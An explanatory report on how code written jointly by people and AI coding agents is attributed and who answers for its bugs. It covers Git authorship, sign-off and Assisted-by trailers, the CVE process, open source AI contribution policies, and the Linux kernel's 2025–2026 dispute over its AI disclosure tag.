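# Provenance and accountability for bugs in code written by people and AI together

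## How software records who wrote a change and who vouched for it

Provenance is the record of where a piece of code came from: which person or model produced it, when, and with what tool. For decades that record could be short, because a person typed the code and the project's history kept their name. Much software now comes from a person and an AI model working on the same file, often through a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and prepares changes on a person's instructions. A typical project's history still has a place for a person's name but no required place for a model's.

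A bug in code written by people and AI together raises the questions of who wrote the faulty line (provenance), who vouched for it (accountability) and who pays for the damage (liability). Accountability is the duty to explain, fix and stand behind code, whoever typed it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm the code caused. A freelancer who writes, checks and sells a small program alone is the answer to all three questions. In a company, a model may have produced the line, an engineer may have approved it, and the employer may face the customer's claim. Even perfect proof of what the model wrote would not show who approved it or who owes the customer money.

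### Commits and the names on them

Most software projects keep their history with Git, a program that stores it as a series of commits. Each commit records a change to the project's files, a date, a message describing the change, and the names of an author and a committer. According to *Viewing the Commit History*, a chapter of Git's handbook, the author originally wrote the work and the committer last applied it. The names differ when, for example, a volunteer emails a patch (a change packaged as text) to a project and a core member applies it.

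Git takes the names and email addresses of a commit's author and committer from the user.name and user.email settings on the computer. By convention, according to Git's configuration reference, the name is some form of a personal name. When a coding agent runs the commit command on a developer's computer, the commit therefore lists the developer as author by default, even if the model wrote every line. A developer or the agent's maker can override the settings to name a model instead, and Git doesn't verify the name.

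Further names go into the commit message. A trailer is a structured line at the end of that message, made up of a key, a colon and a value. A message with two trailers might look like this:

```
Load thumbnails faster

Fetch small images first and the full photos later.

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Alice <alice@example.com>
```

Programs that search for trailers look for a group of these lines at the end of the commit message, after a blank line, as Git's manual explains. They will miss the same words in the middle of a paragraph.

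The Co-authored-by trailer credits an additional author. GitHub, the largest site for hosting Git projects, counts the commit as a contribution by each co-author whose email address matches a GitHub account, according to its documentation page *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization*. Some AI coding tools add a Co-authored-by trailer naming themselves, and some projects ask for a separate Assisted-by trailer, with rules that vary by project.

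### What Signed-off-by certifies

The best-known trailer, "Signed-off-by:", is older than Git. In the early 2000s the SCO Group, a software company, claimed that the Linux kernel contained its code without permission. Kernel developers rebutted such claims partly by searching mailing-list archives from as far back as 1992. To avoid such searches in the future, Torvalds suggested in *RFD* (a "request for discussion") in May 2004 that everyone who handles a patch on its way into the kernel add a "Signed-off-by:" line with their name and email address.

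The line refers to a short text, the Developer Certificate of Origin or DCO. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces the current version and explains it. By signing off, contributors certify that one of these descriptions fits what they submit:

- they created it, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open source licence;
- it builds on earlier work which, to the best of their knowledge, carries an open source licence that lets them submit it with modifications;
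- somebody else who certified the same things gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

Contributors do not have to say which description applies. Under a clause added in version 1.1, they also agree that the contribution and the sign-off stay on public record indefinitely.

The DCO concerns rights and contains no promise that the code works, that anyone tested it or that it is free of security holes. The Linux Foundation explains that it is a one-way statement by the contributor, not a contract or a licence. A bot can report a commit that lacks the sign-off line, but it checks only the line's presence and format, not whether the statement is true. Git's developers have ruled out a setting that would turn on the sign-off option for every commit, but the manual for trailers includes a small script that comes close, taking the name from the settings and adding a sign-off wherever one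 is missing. A sign-off alone is therefore weak evidence that a person read the change.

It does tell people whom to contact. Torvalds wanted to see the whole path of a patch because he knew the maintainers who sent him changes, each responsible for part of the kernel, but often did not know the original authors. He wrote that the plan was "not about proving authorship". In a reply on the kernel mailing list on 25 May 2004, he argued that the people who approve a change matter as much as its writer, since they could have stopped the problem and usually know why the code went in.

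In his example, a change causes strange behaviour, and the aim is to get the people who wrote and approved it to look at the problem.

He also refused to create different kinds of sign-off. Every sign-off was to have the same technical meaning, "I have the right to pass on this patch", as Torvalds put it a day earlier. When a patch has several sign-offs, their wording therefore doesn't show who wrote it and who forwarded it, so the trailer is a better record of who vouched for a change than of who wrote it.

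### Review, squash merges and git blame

In most companies, the vouching happens in code review. A developer works on a branch, a separate line of commits, and opens a pull request, a request to merge the branch into the main code. A colleague reads the changed lines, comments, and approves or objects. The approval normally stays on the hosting site with the pull request. It enters the Git history only if someone adds a trailer such as Reviewed-by to the commit message.

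Many teams use a squash merge, which combines all commits of a branch into one when the branch is merged into the main code. This keeps half-finished steps out of the history, but according to GitHub's guide to merge methods, the team loses information about who authored the squashed commits and when they made particular changes.

Trailers can disappear in the same step. The GitLab feature request *Include Co-authored-by lines from MR commits in squash commit message* describes how this happens on GitLab, another hosting site. GitLab can add a Co-authored-by line to the squashed commit for each commit author on the branch, but it drops any Co-authored-by lines that those commits already had. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which often appears only in a trailer, therefore loses its credit, while a human colleague with commits of their own keeps it.

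A programmer tracing a bug usually starts with git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file, along with the author's name and the date. The name comes from the commit's author field, so code that an agent committed under a developer's settings appears under the developer's name. Git blame doesn't show trailers. Even the fuller output that Git provides for other programs includes only the first line of the commit message, and trailers come at the end.

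The last person to change a line also may not have written it. Anyone who reindents a file becomes the last person to have changed most of its lines. The developers of Chromium, the open source browser behind Google Chrome, made *git-hyper-blame*, a variant of `git blame` that ignores mass reformatting and renaming. Git itself has an option that skips a chosen commit and attributes its lines to an earlier commit that changed the same line or one nearby. Both tools skip whole commits, so they cannot separate new code from its reformatting once a squash merge has combined them into a single commit. Some newer tools keep line-by-line records of AI authorship for this reason.

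Git blame has another gap that matters for security. It annotates only the lines present in a file, so it shows nothing about lines that someone deleted or replaced. If the fault is a check that nobody wrote, a reader can look up only the lines around where it should be.

### From a bug to a CVE

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to expose data, alter it or make the product unavailable. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2020-5229, is a public label for one disclosed vulnerability, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one.

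The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out who assigns CVE identifiers. Software suppliers, open source projects, researchers and national response teams can all qualify. The organisation whose remit fits best, often the product's supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body judges whether the vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another organisation to assign the identifier. An organisation must publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing an identifier it has assigned.

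A CVE record must identify at least one affected product, the type or cause of the vulnerability, and a public reference with more detail. That reference may be an advisory, in which the supplier describes the flaw and tells users what to do about it. The fix commit repairs the flaw, and investigators can work backwards from it to the bug-introducing commit, which first put the flaw into the code. The CVE Program doesn't require the record to include either commit, or the name of the person or model that wrote the faulty code.

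The CVE system works less well for services that run only on their owner's servers. Their vulnerabilities can receive a CVE, with a tag for hosted services, and the rules recommend but do not require one when the flaw could cause significant harm. Customers have no update to install, and the CVE rules may allow a company to repair its server and publish nothing.

### What a provenance record is for

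In *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) gives several practical reasons to record AI's part in a change. A record can help an engineer find the root cause of a problem that surfaces long after the code was committed, for instance by showing whether the prompt mentioned a requirement the code doesn't meet. It can also help locate other faults with a similar cause. If a model left out a check in one place, it makes sense to search its other changes. Finally, a record can guide code review because, as Spinellis writes, "humans and AI fail in different ways".

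He gives no data for that last premise, and the value of labels for review depends on it. His proposed format adds trailers for the tool, the model, the prompts and the role AI played. These can optionally go in Git notes, which are annotations that keep the commit message short.

These uses tolerate some error. A rough label is enough to decide which 200 commits to reread first. The same label needs to be more reliable when it supports a claim for damages, because the party it disadvantages has a reason to dispute it.

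### The deleted albums

In an invented example, a developer at a company that stores customers' photos asks a coding agent for a function that deletes an album, and the agent writes 40 lines. The function takes the album's number from the request, finds the photos, removes them from storage and deletes the album's entry. It should first check that the user who sent the request owns the album, and refuse if not, but the agent leaves this check out. Customers who delete their own albums notice nothing, because they would have passed the check.

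The developer renames variables to match the rest of the code and rewrites 8 of the lines. A colleague reads and approves the pull request. An automatic formatter standardises the file's spacing and line breaks without changing what the code does. The developer then squash-merges the branch, which adds one commit to the main history, under the developer's name, containing the agent's lines, the developer's edits and the formatter's changes.

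Nine months later, a stranger with an ordinary account uses other customers' album numbers to request that the service delete their albums, and the service does so.

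## Rules that software projects set for AI-written contributions

The photo company could have told its developers to label code that an agent wrote, or to keep agents out of its code. Open source projects have tried both, and several rules in between. They accept changes from strangers and publish their rules, so their arguments are easier to follow than those inside companies. Most of these projects' rules cover the use of large language models (LLMs), the models behind coding agents and chatbots.

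### Bans and prior approval

Gentoo, a Linux distribution (an operating system assembled from the Linux kernel and other free software), banned AI-assisted contributions on 14 April 2024. Its council voted unanimously to forbid any content created "with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools" (Górny, 2024). The wording covers both code and documentation, whether a model generated whole files or only helped a little. The council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

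heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* reports Górny's reasons. He distrusts AI companies on copyright. He accepts that an LLM can help a programmer who knows the subject, but he doesn't trust every contributor to use one that way, since the models are good at "producing plausible-looking nonsense". His ethical objections include wasted energy, the dismissal of IT workers, and spam. Of these reasons, only the one about quality concerns bugs.

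NetBSD, another free operating system, lets developers commit AI-generated code only with prior written approval from core, the group that runs the project. Its guidelines already told developers not to commit "tainted" code, meaning code whose licence might not let the project import and redistribute it. In May 2024, a developer added that code from tools such as Copilot or ChatGPT is "presumed to be tainted code" (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024). For code by other people, the guidelines tell developers to ask the author whether they copied anything. A model cannot answer that question reliably, so the presumption is hard to rebut.

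QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, based its ban on the Developer Certificate of Origin, under which contributors certify their right to submit code. QEMU's *Code provenance* explains that contributors must understand the copyright and licence status of their code, and that this status is unsettled for a model's output. Training material often includes code under restrictive terms, and even open source licences can conflict with QEMU's own. From 2025 the project therefore declined any contribution it knew or suspected had been written with AI. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if they kept its output out of the patch.

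The ban was provisional from the start. Daniel Berrangé, who submitted it, expected the legal questions to be resolved and the tools to mature, and wrote that it was "best to start strict and safe, then relax".

### Why QEMU relaxed its ban

A year later QEMU's developers took up that offer. Bonzini (2026) argued in *docs/devel*, a patch proposed in May, that the legal worry was the same but the balance of risk had changed. Projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not had serious legal trouble, and the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. But volunteers lack a company's legal backing, and even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time.

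Bonzini's answer was to allow AI where the project could easily undo the damage. Contributors could use it for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Using AI for core code, which other parts depend on and which is hard to discard years later, required a maintainer's agreement beforehand. The limits also protected reviewers, because AI makes a patch easier to produce but not easier to understand, and a reviewer "can no longer assume that the submitter has reasoned through every line".

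Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected that if the limits exist to spare maintainers work, a maintainer can reasonably waive them, but if they exist to contain the harm from a copied passage, the project should enforce them everywhere. Michael Tsirkin answered that a maintainer can tell when code is so specific to QEMU that accidental copying is almost impossible. Bonzini gave the example of code that has to follow a kernel interface while the interface is still changing. He said AI could make the adjustments, and it would make little sense to keep them separate from the original code, which a person had designed. That is a sensible way to work, but it loses the separation that an investigator would later want.

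Maydell also had doubts about AI-written documentation. Unlike code, documentation doesn't have to compile or pass tests, so only human readers can catch its errors. Ideally it also records what the developers intended, but a model that writes it from the finished code can only describe what the code does. In the deleted-albums example, such documentation would describe a function that deletes any album whose number it receives, and the missing ownership check would look intentional.

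QEMU replaced its ban on AI-written code in December 2026. According to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project now accepts such code under certain conditions if it is labelled, and the person who submits it takes responsibility for it. The project still does not accept large AI-written changes because its developers have not agreed on them. Only people may write to maintainers, open pull requests or post comments, though they may use AI to correct their grammar.

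Other projects have loosened or tightened their rules. Libreboot, which makes free start-up firmware for computers, replaced its total ban in November 2026 with a policy of reducing AI code while allowing exceptions (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026). The same autumn, *Add QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026) proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS. OpenNET also lists a ban at OpenJDK, the open source version of Java. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) says, without giving a count, that most open source projects have banned or heavily curtailed LLM contributions. Fedora, Kubernetes and Debian, all large projects, allow them.

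### Labels in the commit message

Fedora, a Linux distribution, permits AI-assisted contributions. Under its *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, the contributor "is always the author" and is accountable for the whole contribution. Contributors must disclose AI use when a significant part of the work comes from a tool "without changes". They should disclose other uses where that might help, but need not mention routine grammar and spelling corrections. For work in Git, Fedora recommends disclosing AI use with an Assisted-by trailer. Fedora's council approved the policy in 2025 after several weeks of discussion. LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025) notes that the final text differed substantially from the first proposal.

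Whether Fedora requires a label on the album function depends on how "without changes" is read. The developer rewrote 8 of the agent's 40 lines and renamed variables in the rest. A strict reader would call the remaining 32 lines the agent's work and require a label. The developer could argue in good faith that the code had changed, in which case Fedora only recommends one. Ten minutes of renaming may be enough to remove the requirement without making the code any safer.

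The Apache Software Foundation, which houses hundreds of open source projects, recommends a "Generated-by" line in the commit message that names the tool. In September 2026, Solus, a smaller Linux distribution, made disclosure, testing and accountability conditions of accepting AI-assisted code, according to Linuxiac's *Solus Linux Adopts Formal AI and LLM Contribution Policy* (2026).

Bonzini designed QEMU's label, the trailer `AI-used-for:`, to record the kind of work AI did, such as code, tests, documentation or research. Contributors can add a remark in parentheses, for example `AI-used-for: code (refactoring)`. They don't have to name the model or tool, and they leave the line out if they used AI only for autocomplete or for a check before submitting. They may include prompts if these would help a reviewer.

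It helps a reviewer to know whether AI wrote the code itself or only its tests. But the model's name is optional, and without it an investigator can't look up the same model's other changes. The prompt is also optional, so the record may not show whether the developer ever asked for a given check.

### Disclosure in the pull request

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI use but keeps the disclosure out of commits. According to the project's *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026), a sentence in the pull request description is enough. Contributors may not list an AI as co-author, let it co-sign a commit, or credit it with trailers such as "assisted-by" or "co-developed". The project presents these bans as part of human accountability, since the contributor remains fully responsible for every change and crediting a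 tool could suggest that the responsibility is shared.

The project also closes pull requests whose authors cannot explain a change, and it does not allow AI-written commit messages or replies to reviewers. Kubernetes' *Updates to the AI usage policy* acknowledges that some companies require their staff to use a coding assistant and disclose it in a particular way. An employee whose company requires a trailer cannot follow both the company's rules and Kubernetes' rules.

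Rook, a storage project that runs on Kubernetes, has milder rules. Its *ai guidelines* call AI trailers "not necessary" and ask contributors to describe AI help in the pull request.

This arrangement works for the reviewer, who reads the description before approving, but less well for a later investigator. Someone who has only a copy of the Git repository, such as a company that builds its product from the source, sees a person's name and no sign of AI.

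The Rust programming language's policy on AI-written contributions is mostly about reviewers' time. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that a polished pull request used to show that the contributor had made an effort and understood the change, but no longer does. The main repository had 1,281 open pull requests at the time, and the project had long had more people willing to write code than to review it. Five Rust teams adopted the policy, which applies only to the main repository.

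The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code* requires contributors to find a volunteer reviewer before they submit LLM-written code, and to disclose their use of LLMs in words they wrote themselves. They must also write some parts by hand, including any "soundness-critical" code, on which Rust's guarantees against memory errors depend, and the comments that justify unsafe operations. If the photo company had required access checks to be written by hand, the developer would have had to think about the ownership check before the agent started work.

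### Responsibility without a label

The Linux distribution Debian held a vote on AI-written contributions that ended on 28 August 2026. The proposals in its *General Resolution* (2026) ranged from acceptance to a ban by Matthias Geiger on contributions written with LLMs. *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the winning option encourages disclosure of AI use without requiring it. Under it, contributors are responsible for the quality, correctness and licensing of what they submit, whatever tool produced it, and should not upload AI output without proper human review.

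Contributors may not give an outside AI service information about embargoed security bugs, which developers keep secret until a fix is ready, unless they have explicit authorisation.

Pogorelec criticizes Debian for relying entirely on human review to address AI risk, since review comes under strain when AI increases the volume of code. Debian's reviewers work from the same evidence as before, the changed lines.

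Red Hat's Brooks (2026), in *What should an AI policy actually govern?*, also puts human accountability ahead of bans on particular tools.

Some policies forbid labels that disclose AI use. ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies* offers four ready-made texts that projects can copy, and one of them, *Human Responsible* (2026), prohibits notes about AI tools. Contributors may use any tools they like on their own machines, but they must be able to explain every line and must write every description and comment themselves. The text also lets maintainers close a contribution they believe AI generated, without a detailed explanation. This gives even contributors who used an agent carefully and checked the result another reason not to disclose it.

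This approach makes clear who vouched for the code, but finding out who wrote it depends on the developer's memory, and the developer may have left by the time anyone asks.

### What coding tools write by default

Many contributors leave their tool's default attribution in place. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code left the developer as the author of a commit and added a Co-authored-by trailer naming Claude, which the user could switch off in the settings. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which works on GitHub's servers, named Copilot as the author and the person who had assigned the task as co-author. As a result, git blame showed Copilot's lines under Copilot's name and Claude's under the developer's.

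A coding tool's default settings don't always fit a project's rules. Claude Code's 2025 defaults added a Co-authored-by trailer for Claude, so a developer who used them on Kubernetes would have broken the project's rule against AI co-authors with the first commit. On Fedora, the same commit would have disclosed AI use, but a search for Assisted-by trailers would have missed it. QEMU does not use Co-authored-by for AI.

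Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes subproject, uses an AI reviewer called CodeRabbit, which proposes corrections in pull requests. The maintainers warn contributors not to accept these with GitHub's "Commit suggestion" button, because GitHub then lists the bot as a co-author. Every co-author must have signed the project's contributor licence agreement, a contract about rights in the code. A bot cannot sign one, so the automatic check fails. If a contributor types in the same correction by hand, the check passes, but the commit does not record that the correction came from the bot.

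Projects can in turn influence agents' defaults through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that many agents read. Sjors (2025), in *doc*, proposed such a file for Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, asking agents to add trailers such as "Assisted-by: GitHub Copilot" to commit messages. In his experience, the agent in Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, usually followed the instruction. He added that anyone who wants to hide their use of an LLM can edit the commit message.

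### The album function under each rule

If the developer had submitted the album function to a project with one of these rules and followed the rule, the commit would name the developer in every case. The rest of the record would depend on the rule.

| Rule | Example | What an investigator finds nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Gentoo | No such function, or one that a person wrote |
| Prior approval | NetBSD | Written approval from core, outside the commit |
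| Trailer naming the tool | Fedora | An Assisted-by line, if the developer considers the code unchanged or discloses anyway |
| Trailer naming the task | QEMU | "AI-used-for: code", possibly without a model's name |
| Note in the pull request | Kubernetes | Nothing in the Git history, and a sentence on the hosting site |
| Voluntary disclosure | Debian | Whatever the developer chose to write |
| No AI notes allowed | ai-policy.dev's template | Nothing about AI |

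Even the most detailed of these labels covers a whole commit rather than single lines, and the squash merge could remove it. None of the labels would point to the missing check, and at most they could give the reviewer a reason to look more carefully.

### Rules and compliance

A written rule shows what a project wants from contributors but not whether they follow it. Pogorelec observes that a maintainer who reads a change cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. QEMU's old ban covered "suspected" as well as known use, so enforcement depended on a reader's impression. According to *Debian General Resolution*, a comparison of the ballot options that was made with an LLM, one proposal called a ban unenforceable and another called a complete ban impractical.

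Disclosure rules have a similar weakness, because they give contributors a reason to stay silent. Kubernetes asks for disclosure partly so that reviewers can apply "appropriate scrutiny", and a contributor who says nothing avoids the extra questions. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the code. A label is better evidence that AI was used, though a tool may have added it without the developer noticing.

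In *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, Jordan Petridis (2026) sees shaping social norms as the point of policies on AI-written contributions. On that view, a rule can work without enforcement if most contributors want to stay welcome in the project. Norms can also shift towards not disclosing AI use. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Linux kernel's maintainers dropped their requirement that AI-assisted changes carry an Assisted-by trailer.

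## The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag, a case study

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, proposed a rule on disclosing AI use in July 2025, adopted it in January 2026 and agreed to drop it in October 2026. They work on public mailing lists, so outsiders can read most of the argument in the participants' own words.

Kernel developers email patches to the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel, called a subsystem. A series of patches usually starts with a cover letter, which introduces the series and stays out of the Git history. In a single patch, the developer can put similar comments below a line of three dashes, and Git discards them when the maintainer applies the patch. Trailers, which kernel developers call tags, go above the dashes and remain in the history. Much of the dispute was about whether a note on AI use should stay in the history or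 only be shown to the reviewer.

### The proposal of July 2025

In *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, the kernel developer Sasha Levin (2025) proposed a shared rules file for seven coding assistants, including Claude and GitHub Copilot. The rules required each assistant to name itself in its commits with a Co-developed-by tag. As a demonstration, Levin asked Claude to correct "dont" to "don't" in a documentation file. Claude committed the correction with a tag that gave its model version and left the Signed-off-by tag for Levin to add.

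Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another developer, replied that the model had developed nothing and had only done a spellchecker's job. Jakub Kicinski wanted the note below the three dashes, since it mattered only during review and would be "just free advertising" in the history. His main objection was that nobody had shown a use for the information. Maintainers are supposed to link each commit to the emailed patch, so anyone who needed the information later could find it there. Kernel developers had also never recorded the exact versions of older tools that found bugs or wrote patches.

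Steven Rostedt and Kees Cook wanted the tag in the commit history to help trace bugs. Rostedt argued that if several developers used the same agent and introduced the same kind of bug, the agent would be the likely cause, and developers could use the tag to find other code it had produced. For security audits, Cook had searched the kernel for every commit by a given set of authors. An agent's commits appear under many people's names, and he did not want to trace them through the mailing list archive, a task he called "doable" but "very annoying".

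Dan Williams answered that the person to blame for a bug is the patch's author, who signed the Developer Certificate of Origin. Three days later, replying to Cook, he accepted that searches like Cook's would become necessary if AI contributions became common. He doubted that a short tag would be enough for such searches, because a model's output also depends on the prompt and any fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose). Later that day Rostedt explained that he wanted only to track down a faulty tool, not to shift blame from the developer to the agent.

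The tag's name changed that same summer. LWN reported that David Hildenbrand, a kernel developer, and Konstantin Ryabitsev, who maintains a tool for handling emailed patches, both suggested "Assisted-by". Ryabitsev had doubts about using a tag at all, and wrote in a separate thread, *docs: submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag* (2025), that the information belonged in the cover letter. Fifteen months later, the maintainers came to agree.

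### The rule that shipped with Linux 7.0

Leading maintainers agreed at their 2025 Maintainers Summit in Tokyo that a person must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin promised to document these points but did not commit to enforcing them.

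He posted his text that December, in *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, said he would apply it if nobody objected. On 6 January 2026 Corbet reported that nobody had, and the document became part of Linux 7.0. The lack of objections was weak support for a rule that depended on people following it voluntarily.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by tag, because only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign off and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate passage asks for a tag in this form:

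```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The second line is the document's own example. Coccinelle and sparse are specialised programs for analysing or changing code. Contributors may list such tools too, but they leave out basic ones such as compilers and text editors.

The kernel's AI document says that agents "must not" sign off, but uses the weaker "should" for adding the Assisted-by tag to contributions. The kernel's general guide to submitting patches was firmer about the tag, saying that people who had used "any sort of advanced coding tool" needed to add it. The only purpose the AI document gives for attribution is to help track AI's changing role in kernel development. It doesn't mention finding bugs or guiding review. Six months later, maintainers were asking each other what the tag was for.

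Torvalds had already questioned how much documentation could do. In January 2026, developer Lorenzo Stoakes asked for firmer language against "AI slop" (careless AI-generated patches). According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), Torvalds replied that the people who send slop don't label it.

### Two reasons for naming the model

On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner asked in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* why the kernel needed to know which assistant a contributor had used. Corbet replied the same day with two reasons, from memory. If a court ruling on copyright went against a particular model, developers could identify the commits that the model might have "tainted". If a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws, they could look for those flaws in commits made with its help. Corbet added that he couldn't guess whether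 either search would ever be useful.

The searches differ in how complete the labels must be. After a copyright ruling, the project would want to find every commit the model had contributed to, because missing even one could cause trouble. A sample is enough to discover a model's recurring mistake. If 200 labelled commits by one model included several functions that, like the album function, lacked an ownership check, the project would know to look for missing checks in all its code, labelled or not.

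The tag is limited for either purpose because, like other projects' labels, it covers a whole commit, and because the same model may behave differently with another prompt, as Williams had pointed out a year earlier.

### The dispute of July 2026

Brauner objected that Git history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies. He saw no use for the details and said that most people outside the core group of contributors would not disclose AI use anyway. He would have preferred to end disclosure altogether. The next day Jeff Layton, another developer, posted a patch to remove the requirement for much the same reasons.

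Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains several subsystems, asked Layton to leave the rule alone. He wrote that the tag was already useful for many patches he received and would become more so, and that he didn't mind which name people put in it. In his next message, he said he had no interest in statistics and wanted to know "how do I review this patch". Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, used the information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it, though he did not need it to be in a tag.

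These replies show that at least some reviewers had a use for the tag, contrary to the charge that it had none. They also suggest that contributors had the same reason not to disclose AI use as under Kubernetes' rule. Layton had asked whether the label would bring a patch extra review or lead maintainers to ignore it, and Pinchart's reference to priority means a labelled patch could wait longer.

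A generic word could easily replace the product's name to meet the advertising complaint, but compliance was harder. Stoakes's reply quoted the developer Vlastimil Babka, who wrote that the rule was impossible to enforce because a contributor can deny using AI even when a patch shows many signs of it, and the maintainer has no definite proof. Babka thought this had already happened in the memory management subsystem. Kroah-Hartman was content to ask people who seemed to be hiding AI use, and if they lied, "that's on them". Stoakes valued the rule because maintainers could use it to start a conversation with those who disclosed AI use and could point to the rule when others misbehaved.

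Another maintainer called the tag noise in the history and did not want "more bureaucracy" that involved chasing contributors. At least one maintainer with a similar view had already removed Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them. Corbet (2026), in a later posting of *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, said this practice seemed to undermine the whole policy. It does so only for people who search the history, because a reviewer such as Kroah-Hartman reads the tag when the patch arrives, before anyone could remove it.

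### When does a patch count as assisted?

Boris Burkov, another kernel developer, suspected that people disagreed about the tag's value partly because nobody had defined when it applied. He listed seven ways to use a model and said he tagged only patches that the model had written.

| How the developer used AI | Burkov's view |
|---|---|
| Had a model write the whole patch in one go | Tag |
| Had a model write it, then reviewed every line | Tag |
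| Explored possible designs with a model, then wrote the patch by hand | No tag so far |
| Debugged or reproduced a problem with a model, then wrote the fix by hand | No tag so far |
| Had a model review a patch written by hand | No tag so far |
| Researched existing code with a model while writing | No tag |
| Learned something from the AI summary above Google's search results | No tag |

He was willing to tag the three middle cases if others thought he should, but he expected that almost every patch would then carry the tag and it would lose its meaning. A stricter developer might tag them all, so the same label could mean that a model wrote the code or only read it.

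Hildenbrand's complaint followed from this. He could not tell whether a model had been used for an untagged patch, and he cared mostly about how models were used, which the tag did not show.

### "Assisted-by: LLM"

As a compromise, Brauner had proposed that contributors write `Assisted-by: LLM` and leave out the product and version. Reviewers would still know to be careful, and the tag would not advertise AI companies' products.

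Under the compromise, the tag no longer serves either use that Corbet had recalled. After a ruling against one company's model, the project would have to consider every commit labelled "LLM". A developer who suspected a pattern of flaws in one model could no longer gather that model's commits, an ability Rostedt and Cook had argued for in 2025. By July 2026, most people arguing for disclosure were thinking about review.

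A short note on what the model did is more useful to reviewers than the model's name. Pinchart suggested replacing the name with a comment, as in `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases`. Ryabitsev tried a more compact form in his own project, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, and found it easy to teach an agent to add it. In 2025, he had wanted no such information in commits. For the album function, his format would at least have shown whether a model had also designed the function or written its tests. An investigator could then ask whether those tests ever included another customer's album.

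Layton preferred to put all this in the cover letter, where contributors could explain their use of AI in more detail without cluttering the commit history. Stoakes replied that a standard tag was easier to spot and search for than "vague paragraphs".

On 22 July Corbet prepared Brauner's simple version for merging and left usage notes for later. Several developers had approved it, including Stoakes and Layton, who had argued opposite sides. Corbet still hesitated because he did not think setting this kind of policy was his role. He asked whether the kernel's Technical Advisory Board, where the policy had originated, agreed, and whether maintainers would stop removing the tag if it were simpler.

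### Counting the tags

Corbet counted 706 commits with an Assisted-by tag in Linux 7.2-rc1, about 5% of the total. This first release candidate is a test version that contains most of the new work for the release. He concluded that some people were following the tagging rule, but that the project should either find a serious way to enforce it or drop it.

For the next version, LWN counted 18,533 commits up to the seventh release candidate, excluding merge commits, which only join branches. About 10% of them (1,884) carried the tag. This count includes weeks of bug fixes after rc1 that the earlier one doesn't, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even if the share did double, we can't tell from these figures whether developers used AI more or disclosed it more often.

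LWN judged the real share of AI-assisted work to be much higher than 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics drivers, guessed that about 90% of contributors were using LLMs. He was estimating people and LWN counted commits, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a disclosure rate.

In September 2026 Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for the unusual size of Linux 7.3-rc2. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could settle the question. That was true in principle, but so many assisted commits were unlabelled that counting the tagged ones would have given only a minimum.

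A voluntary label should have had a good chance of succeeding in the kernel, because contributors already add a sign-off to every patch and experienced maintainers read the submissions. The 10% rate there suggests that a written request alone may not work well in other projects either. It is weaker evidence about projects whose developers leave an agent's default label in place. The kernel project also never tested enforcement. Few maintainers asked submitters about AI, so nobody knows how many would have complied if maintainers had sent back patches without an answer.

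### The decision of October 2026

About 30 kernel developers met in Prague on 8 October 2026 for the Maintainers Summit. According to Linux Stans, which draws on LWN's report, they agreed that the tag no longer served its purpose. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others knew it but didn't disclose that they used LLMs, partly because they feared a backlash. Corbet repeated that the choice was between enforcing the rule and dropping it. Torvalds thought that many people were ashamed to admit using the tools. He worried that a compulsory tag would scare them away.

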